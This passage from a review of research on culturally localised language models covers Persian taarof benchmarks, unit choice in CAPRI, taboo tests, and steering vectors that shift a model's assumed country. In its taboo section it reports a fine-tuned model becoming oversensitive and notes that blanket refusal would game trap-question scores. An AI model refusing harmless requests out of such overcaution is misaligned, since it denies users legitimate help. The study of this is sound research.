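Dorna did not gain facts either. *MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models on 19 Persian data sets, and Dorna averaged 45.3 against Llama 3's 48.3. Dorna scored lower on general knowledge (41.6 against 48.5) and on Iranian law and religious rules (27.2 against 32.9), though higher on reading comprehension (72.5 against 68.7). Several members of the team work at Part AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate Dorna's abilities. Because localisation did not increase Dorna's factual knowledge, comparing it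 with Llama 3 cannot decide between the knowledge and skill explanations. The comparison does show that a model can receive extra training in a community's language without picking up the community's scripts.

People nevertheless preferred Dorna's answers. In Part AI's own evaluation, human raters chose Dorna over Llama 3 in 36.9% of comparisons and Llama 3 over Dorna in 17.4%, with the rest tied. The tasks included summaries, mathematics and questions about the news. For long answers on general subjects, Dorna won 80% of the time and lost 8%. More natural Persian is one likely cause. As the style explanation would predict, people can evidently prefer a localised model even when it doesn't know more or handle a ritual better.

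The default explanation also has some support. The researchers repeated the taarof scenarios without the words "in Iran", and again in Persian. The second and third columns below combine the original scores with the reported changes.

| | English, "in Iran" (%) | English, no country (%) | Persian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 54.5 |
| Dorna | 40.7 | 36.2 | 51.7 |

Dorna leads only when the prompt doesn't mention the country. A model that had learned to assume an Iranian setting without getting any better at taarof would show this pattern. But the lead is only 6 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, and the true uncertainty is larger because many scenarios are variants of one another.

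Persian prompts had a much larger effect on the bigger models. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. Missing facts cannot explain most of the failures in English, because the same models, with the same weights, were given the same scenes in both languages. The default explanation fits only in part, because the English prompts had already placed the scene in Iran. More probably, the models had learned many taarof exchanges from Persian text and reproduced them more readily when writing Persian. That would support one premise of the skill explanation, that models absorb scripts from examples of people using them. But these were general-purpose models, so they had absorbed the scripts without localisation.

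### A second Persian pair

Part AI built Dorna2, the successor to Dorna, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, describe its further pre-training on Persian news, social media, literature and web pages. They tested both Dorna2 and its base model on 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof.

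For each custom, the test has one scene in which people observe it and another in which they break it. In one pair, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering, and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to classify their behaviour as following Persian tradition or breaking it. The test also has multiple-choice questions about longer scenarios and about facts, such as which fruit people put on the table for Yalda night.

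| | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Dorna2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 80 | 73 |
| Scenarios | 53 | 54 |
| Accepting correct conduct | 63 | 91 |
| Rejecting breaches | 73 | 30 |

Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that Persian training made the model more compliant and destroyed its critical reasoning. The second half of that conclusion is too strong. A model that always answered yes would accept all the correct conduct and reject none of the breaches, so the last two rows need to be considered together. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Its measure of the ability is

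d′ = z(share of correct conduct accepted) − z(share of breaches accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell correct conduct from a breach at all. From the published percentages, d′ is about 0.94 for Llama 3.1 and 0.82 for Dorna2. The ability to discriminate was modest in both models and fell only slightly. Most of the change was in how readily the model said yes.

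Every prompt described the model as an expert on Iranian culture, so Dorna2 could not benefit from assuming an Iranian setting by default. Under this condition, it showed no gain in factual knowledge or in judging situations. The result is only loosely relevant to conversation, because many of the items concern omens, weddings and taboos.

A third test, *PerCul* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. It uses short stories that hint at a Persian custom without naming it. In one, a mother circles her daughter with fragrant smoke after hearing of her exam success, and the model has to infer that the mother burned *espand* seeds. Both Persian models tested, Dorna and PersianMind, did worse than their base models, although PersianMind failed mainly by replying that the answer was not among the options. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues suspect that the training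 sets were small and of low quality. If so, these comparisons are better evidence about modest adaptations of small models than about Doubao or Kimi-K2.

### Teaching the ritual directly

The TAAROFBENCH paper also tests three methods for teaching Llama 3 taarof, using 345 scenarios for training and 105 held out for testing.

The simplest method, few-shot prompting, put 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate culturally appropriate replies. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of replies to the same scenario, one appropriate and one not, and trained the model to make the first more probable relative to the second. This also showed the model what to avoid, which matters when the usual mistake is a pleasant reply that would be fine in another culture.

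| Accuracy on the test scenarios | Taarof called for (%) | Directness called for (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 37.17 | 62.96 | 43.80 |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | not reported | not reported |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.97 | 77.77 | 63.80 |
| After preference optimisation | 79.48 | 70.37 | 77.14 |

Preference optimisation brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8%, though those speakers had answered a different selection of scenarios. The model also got two more right than before on the 27 test scenarios that called for directness. This suggests that it had not simply learned to refuse everything, but both the sample and the improvement are small.

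The 12 examples did almost as well as supervised fine-tuning on hundreds of replies, which suggests that much of the necessary ability was already present, as the researchers also conclude. But each example shows which norm applies as well as demonstrating a reply, so the gain does not clearly favour skill over knowledge.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model seems to have relied a good deal on learned answers rather than a general skill. Where taarof was called for, it scored 93.50% on the scenarios it had trained on and 58.97% on new ones. The model trained on preferences had not just memorised particular scenes, since it scored 68.39% on its training scenarios and 79.48% on new ones.

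The model could still have learned a separate rule for each type of taarof. The researchers kept all the variants of a scene together in either the training set or the test set, but they did not reserve whole types of taarof for the test. A model might learn from a restaurant scene to insist on paying, then apply that rule at a cinema without having learned anything about when Iranians defer to one another. Testing it on types left out of training would show whether the learning transfers.

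Some of the replies look like formulas. When a friend offered to buy the popcorn at a cinema, the model trained on preferences insisted on paying because the friend was "a guest in our home". The judge passed this reply because it contained the expected move, even though the scene was not set in a home. Another trained model, playing a child offered strawberries by an elderly man on his porch, said it would love some, although it should first have declined.

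Using GPT-4 as the judge may also have inflated the measured gains, because it had written many of the appropriate and inappropriate replies used in training. A model that learned to write like GPT-4's examples might score higher with GPT-4 than with Iranians, and native speakers did not grade the full set of the trained models' replies.

### Choosing how to say it

Taarof changes what a person does, such as accepting or declining. In other situations, often only the manner of a reply has to change. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) isolates this choice of manner. It combines six situations, such as giving criticism or discussing achievements, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife, to make 48 conversations. Each conversation has five possible replies that say roughly the same thing in different styles. For instance, a friend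 who has failed an exam might boast of a superior new study routine or say humbly that the failure was a reminder to work harder.

Three people from each of eight countries chose the most fitting reply. Havaldar and colleagues then defined a range of acceptable styles for each country as

μ ± 0.674σ,

where μ is the average choice on the five-point scale and σ is the standard deviation. For a bell curve, this range covers the middle half. A model's choice counts as correct if it falls within the range after rounding.

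The five models tested, all from US companies, averaged 64% for both the United States and the Netherlands, 52% for Japan and 49% for India. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71% for the United States and 46% for Japan. Havaldar and colleagues interpret this as better adaptation to Western norms.

The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. If three annotators choose replies 1, 2 and 3, the range after rounding includes all three, and a random guess has a 60% chance of being right. If all three choose reply 2, the chance is 20%. A country whose annotators disagree more is therefore easier to get right, and some of the averages may be little better than guessing. Even a good score could come from stored generalisations such as "the Dutch are direct". None of the models was localised, so the study cannot show what localisation adds.

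### Honorifics and refusals in other languages

The grammar of some languages requires speakers to indicate their social relationship to the listener. Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is respectful, *tumi* is familiar, and *tui* is intimate, suitable for a close friend or a child. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 general-purpose models on such forms of address, kinship terms and social customs, including refusals and hospitality. Native speakers wrote all 1,719 items.

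In Bangla, the models tended to be too formal, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. Llama 3 has the opposite problem with taarof, where it is too direct, so telling models to "be more polite" would help with taarof but make their Bangla worse. In both cases, the models default to a manner that is safe in most settings instead of adapting to the people involved.

The scores also suggest that knowing a culture's terms and choosing among them are partly separate abilities. GPT-4o scored 67.8% on kinship puzzles, which require a model to work out, for example, that a mother's brother is *mama* and a father's brother is *chacha*. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89.0%. On forms of address, however, GPT-4o did slightly better, scoring 78.5% to Claude's 75.5%. The kinship puzzles also require several steps of reasoning, so they do not measure only stored facts.

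The best models scored about 86% on social customs, far above the taarof results. Sijan and colleagues organised these items around 14 cultural scripts in Goddard and Wierzbicka's sense, but the models only had to pick the best of four replies. Recognising a fitting reply may be easier than producing one, although the results cannot be compared directly because the languages, models and scenarios differ.

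*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes J-PragEval, a Japanese test designed so that meaning or grammar won't give away the right answer. In the honorifics items, every option means the same thing, but only one suits the relationship, such as that between a junior employee and a client's senior manager. In the refusal items, some of the wrong options are grammatical but too direct. The researchers wrote all the items in the first version, 56 for each feature, and plan to add annotation by independent native speakers.

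Models can have difficulty keeping to the correct Korean speech level even when they do not have to choose it. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants for South Korea, where the manufacturer sets one of three speech levels and the assistant has to maintain it. They found that current models do so unreliably.

Language models also had trouble as judges. They often confused *haeyo*, the ordinary polite level, with the more formal *hapsyo*, and agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time. When Jeong and colleagues added a simple program that checks the ending of each sentence, agreement rose to 94%. A judge that misses a difference marked in the grammar may well miss subtler ones, such as whether a refusal is sincere.

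## Knowing a convention and failing to apply it

The skill explanation assumes that language models can store a convention and still not follow it. If models always acted on what they could state, a localised model could improve only by learning more. The taarof results suggest a gap between knowledge and conduct, because models that failed in English often succeeded in Persian, but they concern a single custom. Several studies from 2026 test both knowledge and conduct in the same general-purpose models across many countries.

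### The user's country and the user's units

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, chose a convention that few people would dispute. A French user expects a temperature in Celsius, and an American expects one in Fahrenheit. The paper's data set, CAPRI, contains 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot, each ending with a question about a picture, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. In 3,672 of the conversations, the answer needs a unit or a currency. The rest concern vaguer expressions such as "evening" or "few".

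The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The conversations reveal the user's country to different degrees. At the weakest level, the model is given only the final question. At the next, it is given a conversation with no clues. Three more levels contain one or two indirect clues. For example, when asking about a chair delivery, the French user gives the postcode 44200 and the name Marion Lefebvre, while the American gives 90210 and Emily Johnson. At the strongest level, the user says "I am from France".

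Miao and colleagues gave the models two tasks. One was to name the user's country. The other was to play the chatbot and answer the question, and here a program checked only whether the unit suited the user. They relate the tasks with a formula:

P(unit | conversation) = Σ P(unit | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation),

where the sum runs over all possible countries. If a model is 80% sure that a user is French, and always gives French users prices in euros, it should answer in euros at least 80% of the time. A lower figure means that it either lacks the link between France and the euro or does not use it.

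A single clue raised the models' accuracy in naming the country from near zero to about 80%. Their accuracy in choosing the unit started at 30–60% and improved much more slowly. With two clues, they named the country almost perfectly but still chose the right unit less often. The prompt had told them to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background, so a missing instruction does not explain their errors.

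Most of the ten countries use the metric system, so the scores for units need a baseline. Based on the published counts, a program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in 74% of the conversations. A model therefore has to score above 74% for its total alone to show that it adapts to the user.

People who had lived in the countries concerned did better, choosing the right unit in 91% of conversations. However, Miao and colleagues also included some American conversations, and on these the annotators from other countries scored only 75%. People's high scores on their own culture may therefore also come partly from habit, as the default explanation would predict for a localised model.

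### When reasoning supplies the missing step

Miao and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering, which improved their choice of units. The improvement was larger when the researchers told the models to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, the best model in each family chose the right unit at least as often as it had named the right country.

This is the best evidence that the models had the necessary facts but did not combine them. The instruction did not mention France, euros or Celsius, and the models' weights stayed the same, so whatever they needed to answer correctly must already have been in the conversation or the network. The evidence is indirect, because CAPRI does not separately test whether models know which units a country uses. It also does not cover every model. Llama-3.2-11B kept choosing unsuitable units even when users stated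 their country, so it may have lacked a usable link between countries and units.

Smaller models gained less from the instruction. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for an explicit step from country to unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". They found one in 3% of cases for the smallest Gemma 4 model, 37% for the next size and 93% for the largest. The search relied on connecting words such as "so" and "therefore" and missed some reasoning that made the link without them, but the difference between sizes is large.

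The smallest models accept the premises but do not draw the conclusion. The large ones draw it once they are prompted to take the intermediate step.

If reasoning can substitute for a skill, the skill explanation becomes narrower. A general-purpose model that reasons would be like the beginner in Anderson's account of learning, and a localised model that responds appropriately without reasoning first would be like the practised speaker. The localised model would be faster and more reliable, but this advantage could shrink or vanish when both models had time to reason.

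Choosing a unit is unusually easy, however, because anyone who knows the country can look up the answer in a short table. A table can't determine what to say to a friend whose marriage is failing, because that also depends on age, closeness and what the friend has just said. Reasoning might still help, but it would have to do much more than connect two facts.

The language of a conversation can partly replace the reasoning step. In a small check, Miao and colleagues translated the questions about price into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to Qwen3-VL-32B without reasoning. The model then identified the country easily and chose the right currency more often, although it still answered in dollars 29% of the time when it saw only the question and 5% when the conversation contained clues. Persian prompts had a similar effect on taarof. A model seems to apply a community's conventions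 more readily when prompted in that community's language than when given a clue in English.

Answers can also change in response to a clue without becoming more suitable. CAPRI's remaining conversations include questions such as whether a clock in a picture shows afternoon, evening or night. People in different countries divide the day differently, so Miao and colleagues set no correct answer and looked at how the models' answers changed. For one clock time, a single clue changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the model reacted more to the presence of a clue than to the country it indicated.

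### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

In China, "wearing a green hat" means that a man's partner has been unfaithful, so a green hat makes a bad present. In Saudi Arabia, green has good associations. For *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,021 cultural taboos from 77 countries and territories and wrote three types of question about them in English, Chinese and Spanish.

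Direct questions test whether a model recognises the taboo, for instance by asking whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. Trap questions hide the taboo in a request, such as one for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. A third type tests whether the model is too cautious, using a case where the taboo does not apply, such as giving the hat to a Saudi. GPT-4o judged the replies to the trap questions, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

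The next table shows how two models handled the taboos in English. The second row is the knowledge–behaviour gap.

| | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the taboo and respects it | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Recognises the taboo but breaks it | 68.2 | 63.2 |
| Does not recognise the taboo and breaks it | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Does not recognise the taboo but happens to respect it | 1.2 | 3.0 |

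In Chinese the gap was 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 49% for Qwen3-8B, and in Spanish it was 64% and 61%.

Recognising a taboo made almost no difference to whether the models broke it. The figures in the table imply that GPT-4o-mini broke 71% of the taboos it recognised and 73% of those it did not, while Qwen3-8B broke 69% and 62% respectively. The percentages for unrecognised taboos are rough because few taboos are in that group. The study's measure of recognition also seems generous. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini recognised 95% of the taboos, although it answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly.

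Much of the gap comes from how the researchers built the test. Their prompt asked GPT-4o to write requests that would push a model into ignoring the taboo, and their guidelines told annotators to delete any that failed to do so, which selects for requests that models are likely to handle badly. A reply also counted as a violation if it avoided the offensive suggestion but did not point out the trap. Some requests are hardly improper. One example in the instructions for writing traps asks for a short story about two people smoking together in a Spanish café, where smoking is banned, but a novelist could write that scene without offending anyone. The 68% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o-mini would offend in ordinary use. The test does show that a model can answer a question about a taboo correctly and then help someone break it.

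Unlike the taarof benchmark and CAPRI, this test showed no sign that questions in a community's language lead models to apply its norms. The models tended to break taboos more often when the culture was close to the one associated with the language of the question. He and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious about cultures that seem distant from that language. If so, a model may need to recognise a setting as unfamiliar before it treats a request as possibly offensive.

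He et al. also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to see whether training could help it apply the conventions it knows. They used 658 new trap questions, 2,432 items based on the World Values Survey and 24 direct questions. The example answer to each trap question declines the request, explains the taboo and suggests an alternative, such as a hat in another colour. In English, the share of taboos that the model recognised but broke fell from 63% to 22%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose only from 75.6% to 78.1%.

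The model's conduct therefore changed a great deal while its stated knowledge changed little, as the skill explanation predicts. But general caution could produce much of this pattern, since a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the trap questions. When He and colleagues trained the model only on trap questions, violations fell just as far, to 22%, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions dropped to 69% because the model had become oversensitive. Adding the survey items restored the accuracy. However, the researchers tested for excessive caution only with yes-or-no questions, so they did not check whether the final model also declined harmless requests for help with presents.

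### Recognising a style and writing in it

People can show that they know a convention by explaining it, or by recognising that a phrase sounds right for a place, even if they can't produce such a phrase themselves. *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares recognising such phrases with producing them, using film titles and advertising slogans from Hong Kong and mainland China. The film *Sleepless in Seattle*, for example, has a nearly literal title on the mainland, while its Hong Kong title means "The Sky of Destiny". A mainland slogan against drink-driving tells people not to drive if they drink, while a rhyming one from Hong Kong means roughly "drink drunk, crash to pieces".

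The collection contains 2,837 slogans and 1,530 films with both titles. In the recognition task, 18 models had to identify where a title or slogan came from. In the production task, they had to write one in the style of a given place, and a trained classifier classified the result by the style it resembled.

The best model identified the origin of 80% of the titles and 83% of the slogans, compared with 90% and 93% for people. Most models found slogans easier to recognise than titles, presumably because slogans are longer and contain more clues. However, models were better at writing titles than slogans. The classifier accepted many models' Hong Kong titles more than 80% of the time, but most scores for slogans were between 45% and 65%.

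Wang and colleagues conclude that recognition and production are decoupled, but their scores support this less clearly than their wording suggests. Across the 18 models, accuracy in recognising titles correlates at about 0.77 with the average production score for titles in the two styles, so models that recognise titles well tend to write them well too. The correlation for slogans is weaker, at about 0.40, which with so few models could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, was the best at recognising slogans, yet fewer than half of its attempts at Hong Kong slogans passed.

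A high production score can also hide a failure to adapt. The classifier labelled 83% of the titles that Gemma-3-4B wrote for Hong Kong prompts as Hong Kong style, but it gave the same label to 78% of the titles the model wrote for mainland prompts, so the model's style barely changed with the prompt. Across the models, requesting Hong Kong style instead of mainland style raised the share of titles classified as Hong Kong by 46 percentage points on average, but the share of slogans by only 16 points. These figures are approximate because the classifiers were right about 82% of the time on titles and 90% on slogans.

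Several errors are consistent with the idea that a model can state a rule but not apply it. The models often described Hong Kong slogans as playful and full of wordplay. But every model misjudged a Hong Kong investment fund advertisement that asked how to both attack and defend "between advancing and retreating", mistaking its military metaphor for the grand, abstract style they associated with the mainland. When writing for Hong Kong, they tended to insert the city's name. DeepSeek-V3.2's slogan for an insurance company promised to protect every family in Hong Kong, which identifies the market but has none of the local humour.

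### Right verdicts without the local norm

A model may also act correctly without knowing the local convention. *CultureForest* (2026) tests this with 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Each question uses three norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs. In one question, a young Afghan man at a family reunion in Kabul wants to greet a female cousin. By these norms, he should gesture with his right hand and avoid touching her or winking.

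The questions come in three formats. In the easiest, the model picks the best of four actions. In the next, it sees each action separately and judges whether it is appropriate, and it scores only if all four judgments are right. In the hardest, the model gets no options and describes what the person should do.

Leading models scored above 90% on multiple choice but only 25–53% when they judged each action separately. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which requires all four verdicts to be right. If the verdicts were independent, a model that was right 85% of the time would get all four right in 52% of cases. The models were still clearly better at ranking the options than at deciding whether a given action was acceptable, which is closer to what a conversation requires.

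The researchers tested which norms a model knew by presenting each norm along with a statement that contradicted it. A model counted as knowing the norm only if it called the norm true and the contradiction false. Large models judged actions more accurately when they knew most of the relevant norms, but among the leading models, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy despite knowing the fewest norms. Knowing the norms made almost no difference in the two smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, but clearly helped at 4 billion parameters and above.

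Two examples show how a model can reach the right verdict without using the local norm. In a café in Kyiv, Maksym asks whether the group should greet one another in a particular order. Ukrainian custom sets no order. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not mention this, but reasoned that a fixed order would seem awkward at a relaxed gathering. In Nepal, a foreign businessperson asks for a lower price after the senior manager has confirmed the deal. Claude Sonnet 4 called this inappropriate because it would show bad faith and embarrass the manager. That answer matches the Nepali norm against bargaining after a deal is agreed, but most business cultures would condemn the request too.

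A localised model's reply may suit the local culture because of general tact, and a model with better general tact would do well in many countries without any localisation. A test can rule out this explanation only if the local norm and ordinary good manners call for different replies, as when taarof requires someone to refuse a kind offer.

Reasoning helped less in *CultureForest* than in CAPRI. On the separate verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning and 49.3% with it, and the Qwen models made modest gains. The difference between the tasks may explain this. CAPRI's users do not usually state their country, so a model can improve a great deal by inferring it. The scenes in *CultureForest* already name the place, and the model has to recall several norms and check an action against each. The models in this comparison also reasoned without an instruction to recall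 the relevant norms first.

Supplying the three norms in the prompt raised accuracy. The benefit grew with model size at first and then levelled off, and the leading models kept roughly the same ranking. If missing facts were the only problem, the norms should have brought all the large models close to perfect accuracy. *NORMCRAFT* gives a simple example in which an unchanged model, given explicit guidance on local norms, adds advice on suitable clothing to its answer about sunscreen.

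A model may also be more likely to follow a norm stated in the prompt when the prompt names the country. In *The Culture Within* (2026), Llama, Gemma and Qwen models followed a stated norm in 61–67% of cases from outside the English-speaking world, and in 88–92% when the prompt also named the country. The norm was the same both times, so the country's name seems to have signalled to the models that a departure from their usual conduct was acceptable. This supports the default explanation, since a model that already assumed the local setting would not need the cue. When the prompt stated a false norm, the models chose the right one of two options only 29–44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of their success with true norms may therefore come from following whatever the prompt contains.

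The open-ended answers in *CultureForest* rarely broke a norm. GPT-5.2, for example, complied with 66% of the strictest norms, broke about 0.5% and was neutral on the rest. In the taboo study, by contrast, models broke most of the taboos. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The open-ended questions ask how someone should behave appropriately, which signals that manners are at issue, whereas a request for help choosing a hat does not. Much of the gap may therefore arise because models do not notice that a convention is relevant. This is a serious weakness in conversation, where people seldom say that etiquette matters.

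### How much of the shortfall is missing knowledge

The studies so far concern conventions that people often write down. Units appear in reference works, He and colleagues took their taboos from websites that include many travel guides, and the Cultural Atlas explains customs to outsiders. Models may know much less about norms that nobody thinks to record.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this more ordinary kind of knowledge in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, would be in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the average rating in each society on the survey's scale, from −2.5 to +2.5.

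For each of the 150 combinations, Eriksson and colleagues compared how far the societies differed in the estimates and in the survey:

ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages across societies.

They also calculated the correlation between estimates and survey averages, which shows whether a model puts the societies in the right order. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and +1, and a model estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the ratio is 0.5, because the model makes the societies look too similar.

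The ratios averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The correlations averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, so the models were also wrong about which societies disapproved of a behaviour. Within a single society, the models' ratings varied more across behaviours than the survey ratings did, so the small differences between societies do not come from a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings.

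The models did best on norms about kissing and flirting, and poorly on norms about talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about conduct they consider vulgar. If so, models learn least about the norms that people follow without comment. Local conversations and fiction might still show these norms in use, and further pre-training on such text could add knowledge that few reference works contain.

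This counts against the simple version of the skill explanation, that general-purpose models already know the norms and only need to learn to act on them. But it does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Eriksson and colleagues note that their analyses cannot distinguish a lack of information from a failure to retrieve it or express it as a number. Prompts in the local language improved the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12, so the models had some knowledge that the English prompts did not elicit. But the improvement was modest, and none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

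About 70% of the respondents were students, and the samples did not represent whole populations. This probably matters little for the main result, because the students' averages were almost identical to the overall averages, and GPT-5 did hardly any better when the prompt asked specifically about students.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, the answers were closest to those the model gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. General-purpose models thus seem to default to something like an American setting, or at least to their own representation of one. The default explanation therefore remains possible, since a localised model could improve just by changing that default.

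None of these studies compares a localised model with its base model. Wang and colleagues come close by including SenseChat-5-Cantonese, a model oriented towards Cantonese, the main language of Hong Kong. It recognised 62% of the film titles and 59% of the slogans, the lowest slogan score of the 18 models, and labelled 84% of the Hong Kong slogans as mainland ones. But they did not test its base model, so the effect of the Cantonese training is unknown. A study by He and colleagues did test the same model before and after training, but it used taboos from many countries at once, which is not localisation. The studies establish that general-purpose models often fail to apply conventions they can state, but not that localisation narrows this gap.

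## What can be seen inside the network

A model that gives the wrong answer may lack a fact, or may have the fact and not use it, and its output looks the same in both cases. With open models, researchers can also read and change the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, which sometimes shows which is the case. Most of this work is on general-purpose models, and it is most relevant to the default explanation.

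### The explicit–implicit localization gap

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", but it answers "green" if the question mentions Japan. The example comes from Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, who call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap:

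gap = P(local answer | question in English, country stated) − P(local answer | question in the local language, no country stated).

The questions used to measure the gap cover Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each has one American option and one local one, such as whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. In the explicit version, the prompt begins with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points for the 8B version and 20 for the 70B version. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali questions put to Aya-8B, which its developers built to be multilingual.

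The formula changes both the language and the cue, so a model that reads Bengali badly would have a large gap even if it always assumed a Bangladeshi user. Poor reading is unlikely to be the main cause, however, because the gap shrank greatly for every model and language when Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the question. The word "lira" contains no information about which first names are common in Turkey, so the models must already have had that information.

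Some of the failures were also reasonable. When no country was given, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. A user's language is only a rough guide to where they live, so a careful person might decline too.

### Moving the setting from one prompt to another

To find where a model settles on a culture, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 42 in this case. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another:

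1. The researchers give the model a question in Russian about which name is common "here", with the options labelled A and B. They save the hidden state of the last token after a chosen layer.
2. They give it the same question in English, with the options labelled 1 for George and 2 for Sergey. Left alone, the model chooses 1.
3. They run the English question again, replace the last token's hidden state at the chosen layer with the saved Russian one, and let the model finish.
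4. They repeat this for each layer.

If the model answers with a letter, the patch has carried over the finished answer to the Russian question. If it answers "2", the patch has carried over only the Russian setting, and the model has applied it to the English question. The model answered "2" mainly when the patch was made between layers 23 and 30. Patches in earlier layers had little effect, because the rest of the English prompt overwrote them, and patches in later layers usually produced a letter. Stating the country had a stronger effect than changing the language, but both acted in the same layers.

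Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to produce the local setting directly, with a steering vector. They ran the model on many questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and averaged the last token's hidden state in each group. At a given layer,

v = average hidden state with the sentence − average hidden state without it.

While the model answers a new question that does not mention Turkey, they add this vector to its hidden states:

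new hidden state = old hidden state + α × v,

where α sets the strength. The next table gives the share of local answers. One vector comes from translated questions of all four kinds, the other only from questions about first names.

| Questions | No country stated (%) | Vector from names only (%) | Vector from all questions (%) | Country stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 66.7 | 79.7 | 100 |
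| First names | 60.7 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 90.9 |
| Customs, written by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 78.6 |
| Customs, from CulturalBench | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

The vector from first names raised the share of local answers about cities by 24 points, so it transfers to a different task. On CulturalBench, however, it gained less than 2 points. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked on questions in the other languages, and subtracting them moved the answers towards the American option.

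There is partial evidence for a universal vector that moves a model towards whatever culture goes with the language of the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors of all but one culture and applied the result to the culture left out. On average across the five countries, the share of local answers rose from 59% to 67%, compared with 73% for the culture's own vector and 89% when the prompt stated the country.

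With only two options, however, a vector that meant only "not American" would also do well. The settings suggest that this happened, because the universal vector worked best for the United States when the researchers subtracted it. They repeated the test with five options, one from each country. The universal vector raised local answers from 29% to 44%, the culture's own vector raised them to 54%, and stating the country raised them to 87%. Adding the universal vector now helped with American questions too, so it does more than steer away from the United States. It did little for France, where local answers rose only from 23% to 29%. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that worked best for each culture, which tends to inflate the results.

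### A switch, and what it leaves open

A vector computed from questions about first names is unlikely to contain a list of Turkish cities. If adding it makes the model answer Istanbul instead of Chicago, the model must already have stored the fact that Istanbul is in Turkey. Adding the vector doesn't teach the model a new skill either, since the weights stay the same. The vector seems to work like a switch that changes the location on which the model bases its answers. Fine-tuning on local text could leave such a switch permanently on, and the resulting model would appear to have more knowledge of its culture and behave more suitably without having gained facts or skill.

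This is good evidence that the default explanation is possible, but the questions are very different from emotional conversation, since choosing between Chicago and Istanbul takes no judgement about what to say to whom. In the taarof tests, English prompts that placed the scene in Iran still mostly failed to produce the right conduct, so setting the place is sometimes not enough. The culture's own vector also recovered less than half of the benefit of stating the country.

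The vectors' effects are less clear-cut in free writing. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked the model for a traditional dance and added the Turkish vector, it described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladesh vector, it gave Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. Both vectors moved the model to roughly the right part of the world, but the details it supplied were wrong for the country. A localised model with better facts would still have an advantage in free writing.

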